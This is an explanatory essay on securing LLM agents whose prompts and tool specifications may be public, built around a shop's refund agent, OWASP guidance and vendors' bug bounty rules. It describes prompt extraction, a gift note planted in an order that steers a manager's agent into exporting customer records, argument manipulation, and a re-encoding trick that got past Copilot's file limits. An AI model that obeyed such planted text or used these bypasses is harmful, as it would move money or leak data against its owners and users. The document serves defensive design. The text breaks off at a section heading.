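# Security design for LLM agents whose prompts and tool specifications are visible to users

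## How an agent uses its prompt and its tools

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model works from two standing texts. The *system prompt* holds the developer's instructions, and the software places it in the model's input ahead of anything the user writes. The *tool specifications* describe the tools the model can request, giving each tool's name, what it does and the parameters it takes. A tool may look up a record, send an email, move money or run a program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

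Users can often read an agent's prompt and tool specifications, or get the agent to reveal them in conversation. Developers can respond by guarding these texts more closely, or by assuming that attackers already have them. The second approach follows *open design*, an old principle of security engineering that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except its keys is public. Developers who take this approach need something other than secrecy to stop a customer, a stranger or the model itself from causing an unauthorised action. Where they can put such a barrier depends on how the agent runs.

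### A shop's support agent

For example, suppose an online kitchenware shop has a support agent. Customers sign in and reach it through a chat window, while staff and managers use an internal page. The agent has three tools. `find_order` returns an order's contents, price and status, with any notes on it. `issue_refund` sends money back. `export_customers` writes every customer's name, address and email address to a file. The shop lets customers refund their own orders up to $50, requires staff approval for larger refunds, and allows only managers to export customer records.

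The system prompt might read:

```
You are the support assistant for an online kitchen shop.
Help people with questions about orders and refunds.
Customers may have refunds on their own orders, up to $50.
Larger refunds need approval from a member of staff.
Only managers may export customer records.
Look up the order with find_order before you call issue_refund.
```

And this is a specification for the refund tool, in the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models:

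```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds all or part of an order. Use it only after
    find_order has returned the order. Do not use it for more than $50
    unless a member of staff has approved the refund. Returns a refund
    number, or an error if the payment service declines.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":   {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. K-20417"},
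      "amount_usd": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to refund"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"]
  }
}
```

Anyone who reads these two texts learns that there is a $50 limit, that staff can lift it, and that an export tool exists. They do not learn the shop's payment key, which is stored elsewhere in the software. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and asks for at least three or four sentences on each tool, including when the model should not use it. Developers who follow this advice will disclose a good deal, and the details that help the model use a tool also help an attacker.

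`issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, with no field for who is asking or who approved the refund. A call with a stranger's order number therefore fits the schema as well as one with the customer's own. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a model's calls match the schema, but it doesn't check whether the shop allows them.

### One turn, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle in order K-20417 arrived cracked, and she would like her $38 back.

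The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, sends the system prompt, the tool specifications and the customer's message to the company that hosts the model. That company then merges the prompt and the specifications. Anthropic's interface uses a template to build one system prompt, with the tool definitions first and the developer's prompt after them. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same kind of merging. The model therefore receives the shop's rules and tool specifications as a single text, and a user who gets the model to repeat its instructions may get the specifications too.

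The model answers with a *tool call*, a structured request that names `find_order` and gives K-20417 as the argument. Nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems, because "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that it will when they write their code.

Next, the runtime reads the call, finds the function with that name and runs it. At this step, the runtime gains access to the order database by sending a valid credential, such as a password or an API key, which the shop gave it when setting up the agent. The model does not need to receive the credential. According to Anthropic, the model does not receive the tool's code either, only the schema the developer wrote and the result the developer's code returned.

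The runtime then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and the order record. Anthropic's format puts the record in a separately labeled block inside a user message. The label marks where the text came from, but the model still receives that text in the same input as the customer's complaint and the shop's rules. That input also includes any instruction somebody has written into the order's notes.

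Once the price is in its input, the model calls `issue_refund` for $38. The runtime passes the request to the payment service with the shop's payment key, and the service moves the money and returns a refund number. The model needs no more tool calls, so it writes the customer a reply and the loop ends.

The model never touched the order or the money. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing the action, the user who asked for it, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on agents that hold real authority such as a payment key, therefore places the runtime and the tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, as "an untrusted parser and planner" of text that an attacker may have written.

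Suppose the model had generated a call to refund $380 on a stranger's order. The money would move only if the runtime forwarded the call and the payment service accepted it. Developers can build either one to reject such calls. The sample program in OpenAI's guide checks that the call names a function it has, reads the argument and runs the function. That is enough to fetch a horoscope, but an agent that handled refunds the same way would pay any amount the model requested, up to the payment service's own limits. Anthropic supplies a ready-made tool runner that, according to its *Tool use with Claude*, runs the developer's tools and returns the results automatically. A shop that uses it can still put checks inside the refund function or send each call to a policy engine, a program that tests requests against written rules.

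OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order K-20417, the runtime can supply the order number to `issue_refund` in code. OpenAI presents this as a way to take work off the model, but it also improves security. Neither the model nor anyone steering it can select a stranger's order, because the model's call has no parameter for the order number.

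Anthropic runs some tools on its own machines, including web search, web page retrieval and code execution in its own sandbox. A single request can set off several searches before any of them reach the shop's runtime, so a check there would usually come too late for calls to these tools. Other tools, including a command line and a text editor, run in the developer's application but use specifications that Anthropic publishes, so the wording of those specifications was never secret.

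### Whose permission counts

To decide whether to refuse a call, the runtime must identify the person behind it and what that person is allowed to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a *principal* as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person, an organisation or a program. In the shop, each customer, staff member and manager is a principal, and when a refund goes wrong, it should be traceable to one of them in the log.

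*Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request. Once the customer enters her password, the runtime can tie the conversation to her account. *Authorisation* decides whether a principal may perform a particular action on a particular object, such as whether that account may receive a $38 refund on order K-20417. Surapani and colleagues note that people often confuse the two, although they fail in different ways. A customer with a genuine login is still not allowed to export the customer list. If a customer types that she is a manager, her claim is only more text for the model to read and provides neither authentication nor authorisation.

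The model's choice of a tool doesn't count as authorisation either. Surapani and colleagues include the agent in their hierarchy of principals, below the human user and the company that deploys it, but they treat what it proposes as an input to a decision that software outside the agent has to make.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply here. One of them, *least privilege*, gives each component only the permissions its task needs. While a customer is in the chat, the shop's runtime doesn't need `export_customers`, so it should hold no credential that would allow an export. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that carries the principle further by creating a new agent for each task, passing it only the data the task requires and discarding it afterwards.

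*Complete mediation* means checking every access at the time of the attempt. The shop checks a customer's second refund request against its rules just as it checked the first, and if one response from the model contains two calls, it checks both. Zhang and colleagues stress that checking only the first attempt does not satisfy the principle. The principle is easy to break with an agent, because any number of calls that the customer never sees can follow a single login at the start of a chat.

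### Three sources of a bad action

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* named three dangers: instructions on third-party websites that mislead the model, hard-to-reverse mistakes by the model, and harmful tasks that the user requests. OpenAI kept this division in its May 2025 document on a later version and gave each danger its own safeguards. For example, a monitor pauses the agent when it detects a suspected injection, and the agent asks for confirmation before completing a transaction. The same division applies to the shop, except that Operator worked for its user, while the shop's agent spends the shop's money on behalf of people who may want to cheat the shop.

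The first source is a user who attacks the agent. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for tool-calling agents, defines *direct prompt injection* as an adversary acting as the user and submitting an instruction meant to override the system prompt or redirect the agent. In the shop, a customer writes that staff have already approved a $300 refund and that the usual limit no longer applies. Much research does not consider such a user. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes that users are trusted and that the danger lies in outside content, and Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the user's own requests as benign. That assumption suits a personal assistant, but studies that make it provide little evidence about a customer with a reason to lie.

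By default, this attacker cannot see the prompt, because the runtime sends it to the model's host and shows the customer only the replies. But the customer can question the model about its instructions for as long as the shop lets the chat run. Recovering hidden text this way is called *prompt extraction*, and developers should at least expect users to try it.

The second source is a third party whose text the agent reads. In *indirect prompt injection*, the user's request is harmless, but an attacker has planted instructions in outside content. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and tool results as examples of such content, and treats false entries in an agent's long-term memory as a separate threat. In the shop's case, an attacker could place an order and write an instruction in the gift note. When a manager later asks the agent about that order, `find_order`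 returns the note with the rest of the order. If the model follows the instruction, the agent uses the manager's permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*.

*CounterSteer* (2026) distinguishes two ways such an attack can succeed. In a tool hijack, the attacker makes the agent call a tool the attacker chose, as when the gift note leads to an `export_customers` call that the manager never asked for. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool, but the attacker controls an argument. For example, the manager does want a refund, but the note changes the amount. A check of the tool's name alone would catch the tool hijack but miss the parameter manipulation.

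The writer of the note has no part in the manager's conversation and sees neither the prompt nor the reply. *CounterSteer* also assumes that this attacker cannot change the system prompt or the tool specifications, but the attacker may still have read them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes that the attacker fully knows the prompt templates and the tool schemas, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic version of open design. This seems the safer assumption for a shop, because anyone who can place an order can usually also open the support chat as a customer and use what it reveals to write the gift note. Outsiders cannot learn about an agent this way if only staff can reach it.

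The third source is the model itself, without any attacker. It may read $38 as $380, or refund the wrong one of two orders. It may also overstep by calling `export_customers` when a customer asks for a list of her own purchases, because the file would contain them. Dentosal, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from the Operator card that calls the model "misaligned" when it makes a harmful mistake, and finds the wording a bit weird. The runtime does not need to distinguish an error from a deliberate choice, because the call it receives looks the same either way. Surapani and colleagues assume only that language models are unreliable judges of authority, not that they are malicious.

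The model receives the full prompt with every request. Hiding the prompt from customers and outsiders might slow down attackers among them, but it can't stop the model from proposing a wrong refund even when the $50 rule is in its prompt.

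## The case for assuming that prompts and tool specifications are public

People who favour openness make three requests that are easily confused. They ask developers to design an agent as if attackers had already read its prompt and tool specifications, security teams not to count the extraction of a prompt as a flaw in itself, and companies to publish the text. The first request has the longest history and the best support, and a developer can accept it while keeping the text private.

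### What the enemy may have

The idea comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. One is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like.

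By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant keeping the physical parts of the system secret, such as tables, code books and machines, rather than the key. An army has to give these to many officers and may lose a copy in any battle that one of them fights in, even if nobody turns traitor. A method that needs secrecy is therefore safe only while few people hold it, and Kerckhoffs complained that this more or less restricted coded messages to commanders in chief. He also recalled that a Spaniard stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's generals, and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

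Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975, calling it open design, and gave three reasons for it. Reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough for their purposes, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

In the kitchenware shop, the payment key and the database password are the keys, while the system prompt and the tool specifications are part of the design. If the payment key leaks, the shop cancels it, which makes the stolen copy useless, and gets a new one. The shop can't replace a leaked $50 refund limit this way. It can reword the prompt, but the new version must still tell the model about the same limit and the same tools, and any customer can start questioning the agent about the new prompt that day.

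The shop's customer records are like the message a cipher protects, and open design doesn't make them public. Saltzer and Schroeder define a protected object as a data structure that people know exists but can reach only through the program that manages it. The customer list can be such an object, so an attacker may know that `export_customers` exists and what it returns but be unable to run it.

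A good cipher stays hard to break when the enemy knows the method, because the key is still secret, but an instruction in a system prompt has no key to protect it. If the $50 refund limit exists only there, a customer can get past it by finding wording that makes the model ignore the instruction. Such an agent fails Kerckhoffs's test even if nobody ever extracts its prompt. For the agent to pass, the shop has to enforce the limit in the refund function, so that a customer who knows all about it still gets an error when she asks for more.

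If the shop builds that check and the prompt never leaks, it has lost little, because the check also catches wrong amounts that the model produces without any attacker. If the shop relies on secrecy instead and the prompt leaks, the attacker knows the limit and nothing enforces it. This is probably the best argument for designing for disclosure, since it holds even if extraction is difficult or rare. But it covers only rules that software can check. For example, there is no obvious equivalent in code for an instruction to be wary of customers who report damage suspiciously often.

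Hiding a prompt may delay attackers, but once one customer extracts it, she can share the text with others, and it will help them for as long as the shop keeps using roughly the same instructions. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about ciphers. Some experts thought a cipher only had to stay unbroken for three or four hours, because battlefield orders are soon out of date. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key.

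### OWASP's advice

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, reaches the same conclusion for language models. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the seventh entry in its 2025 list for LLM applications, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords and database connection strings therefore do not belong in it.

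OWASP extends this reasoning to permissions. Suppose a customer extracts the shop's prompt, reads that managers may export customer records, and persuades the model that she is a manager. OWASP accepts that the prompt may have helped her, but it considers the fundamental fault to be letting the model decide who is a manager, which the application's session management and authorisation checks should decide. If the runtime had checked her login, she could not have exported the records, even knowing the rule.

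Hiding the sentence might not have kept the rule from her. OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds. The shop's customers can do this without any skill. One who asks for $60 back on a broken pan is told that staff must approve the refund, while another who asks for $45 gets it immediately. Together they have learned most of the rule, even though the agent behaved as the shop intended.

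This argument is weaker for tool specifications. Customers can guess from a refund that the agent has some way of issuing one. But if the agent never exports anything for customers, its ordinary replies won't reveal that `export_customers` exists, let alone its exact name and parameters. An attacker has to extract the specification or obtain it elsewhere to learn those.

OWASP recommends enforcing security outside the model. Authorisation checks should run in deterministic, auditable software. A separate system should inspect the model's output, because even a model trained not to reveal its prompt may do so. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the privileges its tasks require. The shop could give its customers' agent only `find_order` and `issue_refund`, and add `export_customers` to the managers' agent, so that the customers' agent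 has no export specification to leak.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026, in which the entry on prompt leakage is now LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide that quotes the new edition at length, explains that the entry covers any material in the model's input that the end user cannot see, including tool and function schemas, developer instructions and policy text that the application retrieves. Developers should "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and consider none of it secret. This extends the guidance for agents, because the 2025 entry dealt with system prompts and did not explicitly cover tool specifications.

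The new edition may also have relaxed OWASP's 2025 advice that developers keep user roles and permission structures out of prompts. The shop could hardly follow that advice completely without making its agent worse, because a model whose prompt omits the $50 limit will promise refunds that the refund function then rejects. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the project, the 2026 advice is that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy. Under that wording, the shop can keep the limit in the prompt to guide the model, provided the refund function also enforces it.

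The severity of a leak depends on what the application relied on keeping secret. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary of the new category by the security training company SecureFlag, rates a leak as informational if the text held no secrets or security-relevant logic. It rates a leak as critical if the text held credentials, or if the application relied on the text's secrecy for authorisation and disclosure makes a large theft of data possible. SecureFlag adds that developers should show the model only the tools and parameters each task needs, and keep hints about roles out of tool descriptions. The shop's refund tool does not follow the last recommendation, because its description mentions staff approval.

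Hidden context exposure ranks eighth in the 2026 list, one place lower than its predecessor. Excessive agency, the risk that an agent has more permissions, functions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. This order is only modest evidence that permissions matter more than secrecy. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of the weighting. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. These databases are likely to undercount prompt extraction if vendors decline to call it a vulnerability, and at least one very large vendor takes that position.

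### When a leak counts as a flaw

Microsoft publishes the severity ratings that its security response centre uses to sort reports about its AI systems. It does not treat extracting or reconstructing a service's system prompt, by any means, as a vulnerability. Extracting another user's input to the model is a vulnerability, which Microsoft rates Important if the input is confidential or highly confidential and Low if it is general or public.

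In both cases, someone has obtained text from the model's input that the service did not mean to show them. The cases differ in whose text it is. A customer loses privacy when the complaint and address she entrusted to the shop appear in a stranger's chat, but no other customer loses anything if the stranger reads only the shop's instructions to its agent.

In the same ratings, Microsoft rates it Critical if an attacker can infer or copy a model whose architecture or weights are confidential, which may well be the company's own. So Microsoft treats some of its own assets as secrets but has chosen to leave out system prompts. It gives no reason, although the principle of open design would supply one. A service has to give the model its prompt in every conversation, and the model's replies go to the people who might want to extract it.

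Overriding a prompt is more serious than reading it. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating drops to Important. By this standard, a customer who reads that only managers may export records has not found a vulnerability, but someone who writes a gift note that makes a manager's agent export them has found a serious one.

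This rule is a sensible way for a large company to decide which reports need a fix. A small shop that copied it while keeping its payment key in the prompt would dismiss a report showing that users could extract the key. Developers can safely ignore prompt extraction only after they have designed the system to stay secure when its prompt is public.

### Prompts as documentation

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that a company that hides its agent's system prompt and tool descriptions is hiding "the most useful documentation describing your service" from its most sophisticated users. This argument for openness doesn't depend on whether attackers could obtain the texts anyway.

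This argument has some merit, because the model works from the same text. A help page can be out of date or omit a limit that the company added last week, whereas a tool specification lists the parameters that the agent can fill in. A shop employee who reads the specification for `issue_refund` learns that she should give an order number and an amount, and that the agent will look up the order first.

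The value of seeing an agent's prompt and tool specifications depends on who the users are. Programmers who work with a coding agent all day can use its prompt to find out why it keeps running the tests, or which tool it will choose for a job. A shop customer returning a kettle has little use for a parameter schema and would get more from a sentence on the returns page. Willison makes his claim about sophisticated users, and the shop could satisfy most of its sophisticated users by showing the texts to staff.

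Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps since August 2024. These prompts apply only to its own apps, so a business that builds an agent on Claude decides whether to publish its own prompt. In 2025 the published prompts still left out the descriptions of the apps' tools, such as web search. Readers could see how Anthropic wanted Claude to behave, but they got much less of the information Willison wanted about what the agent can do and how to ask for it.

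OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, two coding agents that run in a programmer's terminal, are open source, and their public repositories have included their system prompts and tool specifications. Publishing these gives up little secrecy, because the programs run on the user's own machine, where a determined user could inspect what they send to the model anyway. The agents also work mainly on the user's files with the user's permissions, so a user who persuades one to ignore an instruction mostly endangers their own work. These agents are evidence that a product can stay useful when its prompts and tool specifications are public, but they are weak evidence that disclosure is safe for an agent whose users may want to steal from its owner.

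### Designing for disclosure without publishing

Fabien Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that the principle does not necessarily imply that a method should be public, only that designers should consider it public while they create it. The shop can enforce the refund limit, the ownership of orders and the restriction on exports in its runtime and still keep its prompt private. If the prompt leaked, those controls would still hold, though the shop may prefer to avoid a leak, for instance because a competitor could copy the wording.

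Kerckhoffs himself wanted openness, and urged the French war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could share with anyone, and that neighbouring countries could even copy. He gave the additional reason that officers who had studied ciphers and learned to break them would avoid the blunders that reveal the key of even a good cipher. Like Willison's argument, this one concerns what people gain from reading the design. It might not hold for a particular agent, but that wouldn't weaken the case for designing the agent as if its prompts and tool specifications were known.

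Microsoft's rule that it will not treat prompt extraction as a vulnerability doesn't commit it to publishing its prompts either.

Publishing prompts and tool specifications does not make an agent secure. If the shop posted its system prompt on its website, that prompt could still be the only thing preventing a dishonest customer from getting a $300 refund. Saltzer and Schroeder hoped that open designs would let outside reviewers examine the protection, but a reviewer would learn little about the shop's protection from the prompt and tool specifications. She could read that refunds are limited to $50, but to check whether that limit is enforced, she would need the refund function's code and the payment service's rules, which a company that publishes only its prompts leaves out.

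## The case for keeping them confidential

There are commercial and security reasons to keep an agent's prompt and tool specifications private, and they are much stronger for some parts of these texts than for others.

### Prompts as property

Anyone who can see a prompt can copy it in seconds, even if it took months to write. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, which covers systems where several agents pass work to one another. They count each agent's prompt, task instructions and tool specifications, the number of agents, and the pattern of who passes work to whom as the developer's intellectual property. Finding a good arrangement takes time and computing power, because a badly arranged group of agents can do worse than a single one. A competitor who obtains the configuration can rebuild the system at very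 little cost. A small company that rents its model may have little to sell besides its configuration.

Commercial developers usually protect a multi-agent system's prompts by exposing only the first agent's input and the last agent's output. Wang and colleagues tested this protection against an attacker who knows only what the system is for. To get the prompt of an agent in the middle, the attacker needs a request to reach that agent, the agent to reveal its prompt, and every later agent to pass the text on until it appears in the final answer. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so if each were 80%, the attacker would succeed about half the time. In the tests, the attack recovered prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87% across 810 synthetic applications. It also worked on real applications on Coze and CrewAI, two platforms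 for building agents.

Synthetic applications may be easier to attack than hardened commercial ones. But the kitchenware shop is more exposed than a chain of agents. A customer writes directly to its one agent and reads the replies, so she has to complete only the second of the three steps.

Hiding a text behind a chat window protects it poorly, which is the best reply to the property argument. A company whose prompt contains years of specialist knowledge could move some of that knowledge into code that runs on its own servers and is never sent to the model. The kitchenware shop has less to lose, because a competitor who copied its six-sentence prompt would still need its own order database and refund function. In either case the loss is commercial, since copying a prompt doesn't move money or export records.

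### Rules an attacker can aim at

OWASP's 2025 entry gives several examples of harmful disclosure, although it advises developers not to treat prompts as secrets. In one example, the prompt for a bank's chatbot limits a user to $5,000 in transactions per day and $10,000 in total loans. OWASP warns that attackers who learn these limits can bypass them, for instance by making larger transactions.

Knowing that a bank's daily transfer limit is $5,000 isn't enough to get past it. Suppose a customer wants to send $8,000 today. If the limit exists only in the prompt, she still has to persuade the model to call the transfer tool, but if she does, the money is sent. Having read the rule helps her a little, because she can invent an exception that fits it, though she could also have learned the limit by asking to send $8,000. If the bank's transfer function instead adds up what she has already sent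 today and rejects any call that would take the total past $5,000, the transfer fails even if she persuades the model.

Knowing the limit can help an attacker even when the bank enforces it. A thief with a stolen password knows how much to take each day without triggering a rejection that might alert someone. If the count restarts at midnight, she can send $5,000 just before it and $5,000 just after. She may infer from the words "for a user" that the bank counts by sender, and try sending money from several stolen accounts to the same recipient. The bank can close these gaps by counting over a rolling 24 hours and by watching recipients too. It could hardly have kept the limit secret, since honest customers need to know it.

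Secrecy matters more for rules that work only if people don't know them. Suppose the shop sends a customer's third damage claim within 90 days to staff for review. A cheat who reads that rule will stop at two claims and open a new account. Enforcing the rule doesn't help, because she never triggers it. If the rule is secret, she can't easily find the threshold by experiment, because each test requires an order, a false claim and some risk of getting caught.

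This is probably the best security argument for confidentiality, but it supports keeping the threshold out of the prompt altogether. The refund function can count the claims and return a message that staff will look into the request, which the model passes on without receiving the threshold. Some guidance can't be moved into code, such as a description of the kinds of stories dishonest customers tell about broken pans. The shop has to put that guidance in the prompt for the model to use it, and has good reason to keep it confidential.

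Filtering criteria raise a similar problem. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to answer any request for information about another user with a fixed apology. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers prompt leaks dangerous because they can disclose a model's exact instructions. An attacker who has read these instructions knows what the filter covers and can recognise the apology when a message triggers it, which makes other phrasings easier to test. Keeping the prompt secret is only a partial remedy, because an agent may explain its own refusals, as Copilot did for the researchers in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. It's safer for the shop to make `find_order` return only the signed-in customer's orders, so that a customer who gets past the filter still can't see anyone else's.

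### What a tool list gives away

A tool list can show an attacker which systems an agent connects to and which functions are worth reaching. In one OWASP example, a prompt names the type of database a tool uses. Different databases accept slightly different commands, so knowing the type could help with SQL injection, an attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. In another, a prompt states that the admin role has full access to modify user records, so an attacker who reads it knows which role to target.

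In the shop, the specification for `export_customers` is the most revealing text. Anyone can guess that an online shop keeps customer records, but the specification also shows that a manager's agent can put all of them into one file with a single call, and it gives the tool's exact name. The attacker can write her gift note with that tool in mind, or ignore the agent and try to steal a manager's password. She would not have learned this from her own chats with the agent, so keeping the specification secret hides more from her than keeping the refund limit secret does.

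Developers can reply that they control how much there is to leak. The specification for `find_order` has to include the fact that it takes an order number, but it can leave out the brand of the database and the name of the server. The function should also send the order number to the database separately from the command. The database will then never run the number as a command, so it no longer matters much whether an attacker knows which database the shop uses.

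The export specification is harder to deal with because the managers' agent needs it. Giving customers a separate agent hides the specification from most outsiders. But an attacker who guesses that managers can export records can still place an order and write a gift note that the managers' agent will read.

### Secrecy as one layer among several

Security engineers often use *defence in depth*, setting up several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still has to face the others. On this view, a hidden prompt is useful even if someone eventually extracts it, as long as extraction takes time and skill and produces a run of odd messages in the shop's logs. Some cheats will give up, and the shop may catch the rest by spotting those messages.

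The argument is sound, but extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. An instruction not to reveal the prompt and an instruction not to refund more than $50 both depend on the model following its prompt. OWASP describes an attacker who extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution, then uses prompt injection to bypass those instructions and run code remotely. Someone who can extract the prompt has a fair chance of managing the injection too. The check in the refund function, however, fails only if the shop's programmers made a mistake. If the shop has that check, secrecy is a more independent layer, but the shop also has less need for it.

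The delay helps only if someone reads the shop's logs in the meantime. Otherwise, an attacker who needs forty messages instead of one will still have the prompt by the end of the afternoon. Secrecy can also make the agent less helpful, because a model told to keep its instructions secret may refuse to tell an honest customer the refund limit.

A bigger risk is that the shop's developers start to treat the hidden prompt as a security control and put off writing the refund check. They can test for this by asking whether they would leave the agent running if its prompt became public tonight. If they wouldn't, they are relying on secrecy for protection that the runtime should provide.

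### What companies pay researchers to report

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws. The bounty rules show which disclosures a company considers harmful enough to pay to learn about.

Google (2023) took a middle position in the criteria for AI product bugs it published that October, accepting reports of prompt extraction "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble" (the initial prompt). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before they had their own programme, contain the same condition. Under this rule, a researcher who extracted the shop's six sentences would probably earn nothing, but the report would be valid if they contained a payment key. Google's table of criteria does not define "sensitive", so whether a fraud threshold qualifies is open to argument.

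In the same table, Google accepted reports of attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, because models "often include sensitive intellectual property." Google evidently wanted to protect its intellectual property but did not extend that protection to the wording of its prompts. This is some evidence against the property argument, though Google owns its models, and a company that rents one might reasonably value its prompt more.

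In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for Google's AI products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the new rules as clearer about scope and rewards. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the rules cover attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, copy a model's parameters, or enable server-side features without authorisation, among other harms. Prompt extraction is not on that list. An extracted prompt would presumably count only if it contained something sensitive or helped the attacker cause one of the listed harms, which is close to the 2023 condition.

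Press accounts differ on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that it is out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. Both may be partly right if Google pays for the harm an injection causes but not for the injection alone.

OpenAI started a safety bug bounty in March 2026 that gives more weight to confidentiality. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), researchers can report outputs that reveal the model's internal reasoning or confidential OpenAI data. The description doesn't mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether they count. SecurityWeek reported that the programme also accepts issues that fall short of a security vulnerability. A company can therefore pay for reports of leaks of its own information without classing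 them as vulnerabilities.

### Russell's dispute with Microsoft

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly disagreed with Microsoft over where to draw this line. He said he had found four security issues in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. TecnetOne, a security company that recounted the dispute, describes direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around Copilot's file type limits, and the ability to run commands inside its isolated Linux environment. Russell got around the file limits by encoding a forbidden file as plain text, uploading the text, and having the file rebuilt inside the session.

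Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the security blog HackingPassion. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that nobody had gained unauthorised data or extra privileges. The decision matched Microsoft's existing bounty rules for Copilot, which list attempts to leak the system prompt among the issues that typically earn nothing, along with injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

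Others defended Copilot by arguing that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so behaviour like this is a known limitation of the technology. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, and concluded that the fault lay in how Microsoft validated user input.

Russell's comparison shows that Copilot's behaviour wasn't inevitable, because Claude could refuse the same inputs, though it doesn't show that Claude would refuse different ones. Nor does it address Microsoft's criterion, which was whether anyone had crossed a security boundary. A user who reads Copilot's instructions in her own session hasn't obtained another person's data, even if another assistant might have stopped her. To meet Microsoft's criterion, Russell would have needed to show harm outside the session, such as commands that escaped the isolated environment.

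Russell's complaint is stronger as a point about quality. If a company limits file types and users can get round the limit by re-encoding a file, the limit isn't working, whether or not the failure counts as a vulnerability. The company should either repair the limit or stop relying on it.

### What should never be in a prompt

Even a shop that keeps its prompt private must leave credentials out of it, because anyone who extracts them can use them without the agent. Someone with the payment key, for example, can send requests straight to the payment service and bypass the refund function's checks. OWASP describes a similar scenario in which an attacker takes a tool's credentials from a prompt and uses them for other purposes.

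Other people's data must stay out of the prompt too. A leak of it is harder to repair, because the shop can cancel a key but can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. Such data can get in by accident, for instance if a developer pastes real complaints into the prompt as examples of how to reply.

For the kitchenware shop, the choices might look like this:

| Content | Where it belongs | What a leak from the prompt would cost |
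|---|---|---|
| Payment key | The runtime's credential store, never the prompt | Fraudulent payments until the shop cancels the key |
| Real customers' complaints | The support records; the prompt gets invented examples | Lasting loss of privacy for those customers |
| Number of claims that triggers a review | The refund function | Cheats stay just below it |
| Signs of a dishonest claim | The prompt, unpublished | Cheats adjust their stories |
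| $50 refund limit | The prompt and the refund function | Very little |
| Tone and wording of replies | The prompt, published or not | A competitor may copy them |

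## Whether models keep prompts secret and obey the rules in them

Suppose the shop adds a seventh sentence to its system prompt, telling the model never to reveal its instructions. A customer who asks to read them is then asking for something the prompt forbids, as she is when she asks for a $300 refund without staff approval. In both cases, the shop's instruction conflicts with the customer's, and the outcome depends on which the model ranks higher. If it ranks the customer's higher, it reveals the prompt in the first case and calls `issue_refund` in the second. Studies of prompt extraction are therefore also evidence about whether models will obey the refund limit.

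### How a model ranks instructions

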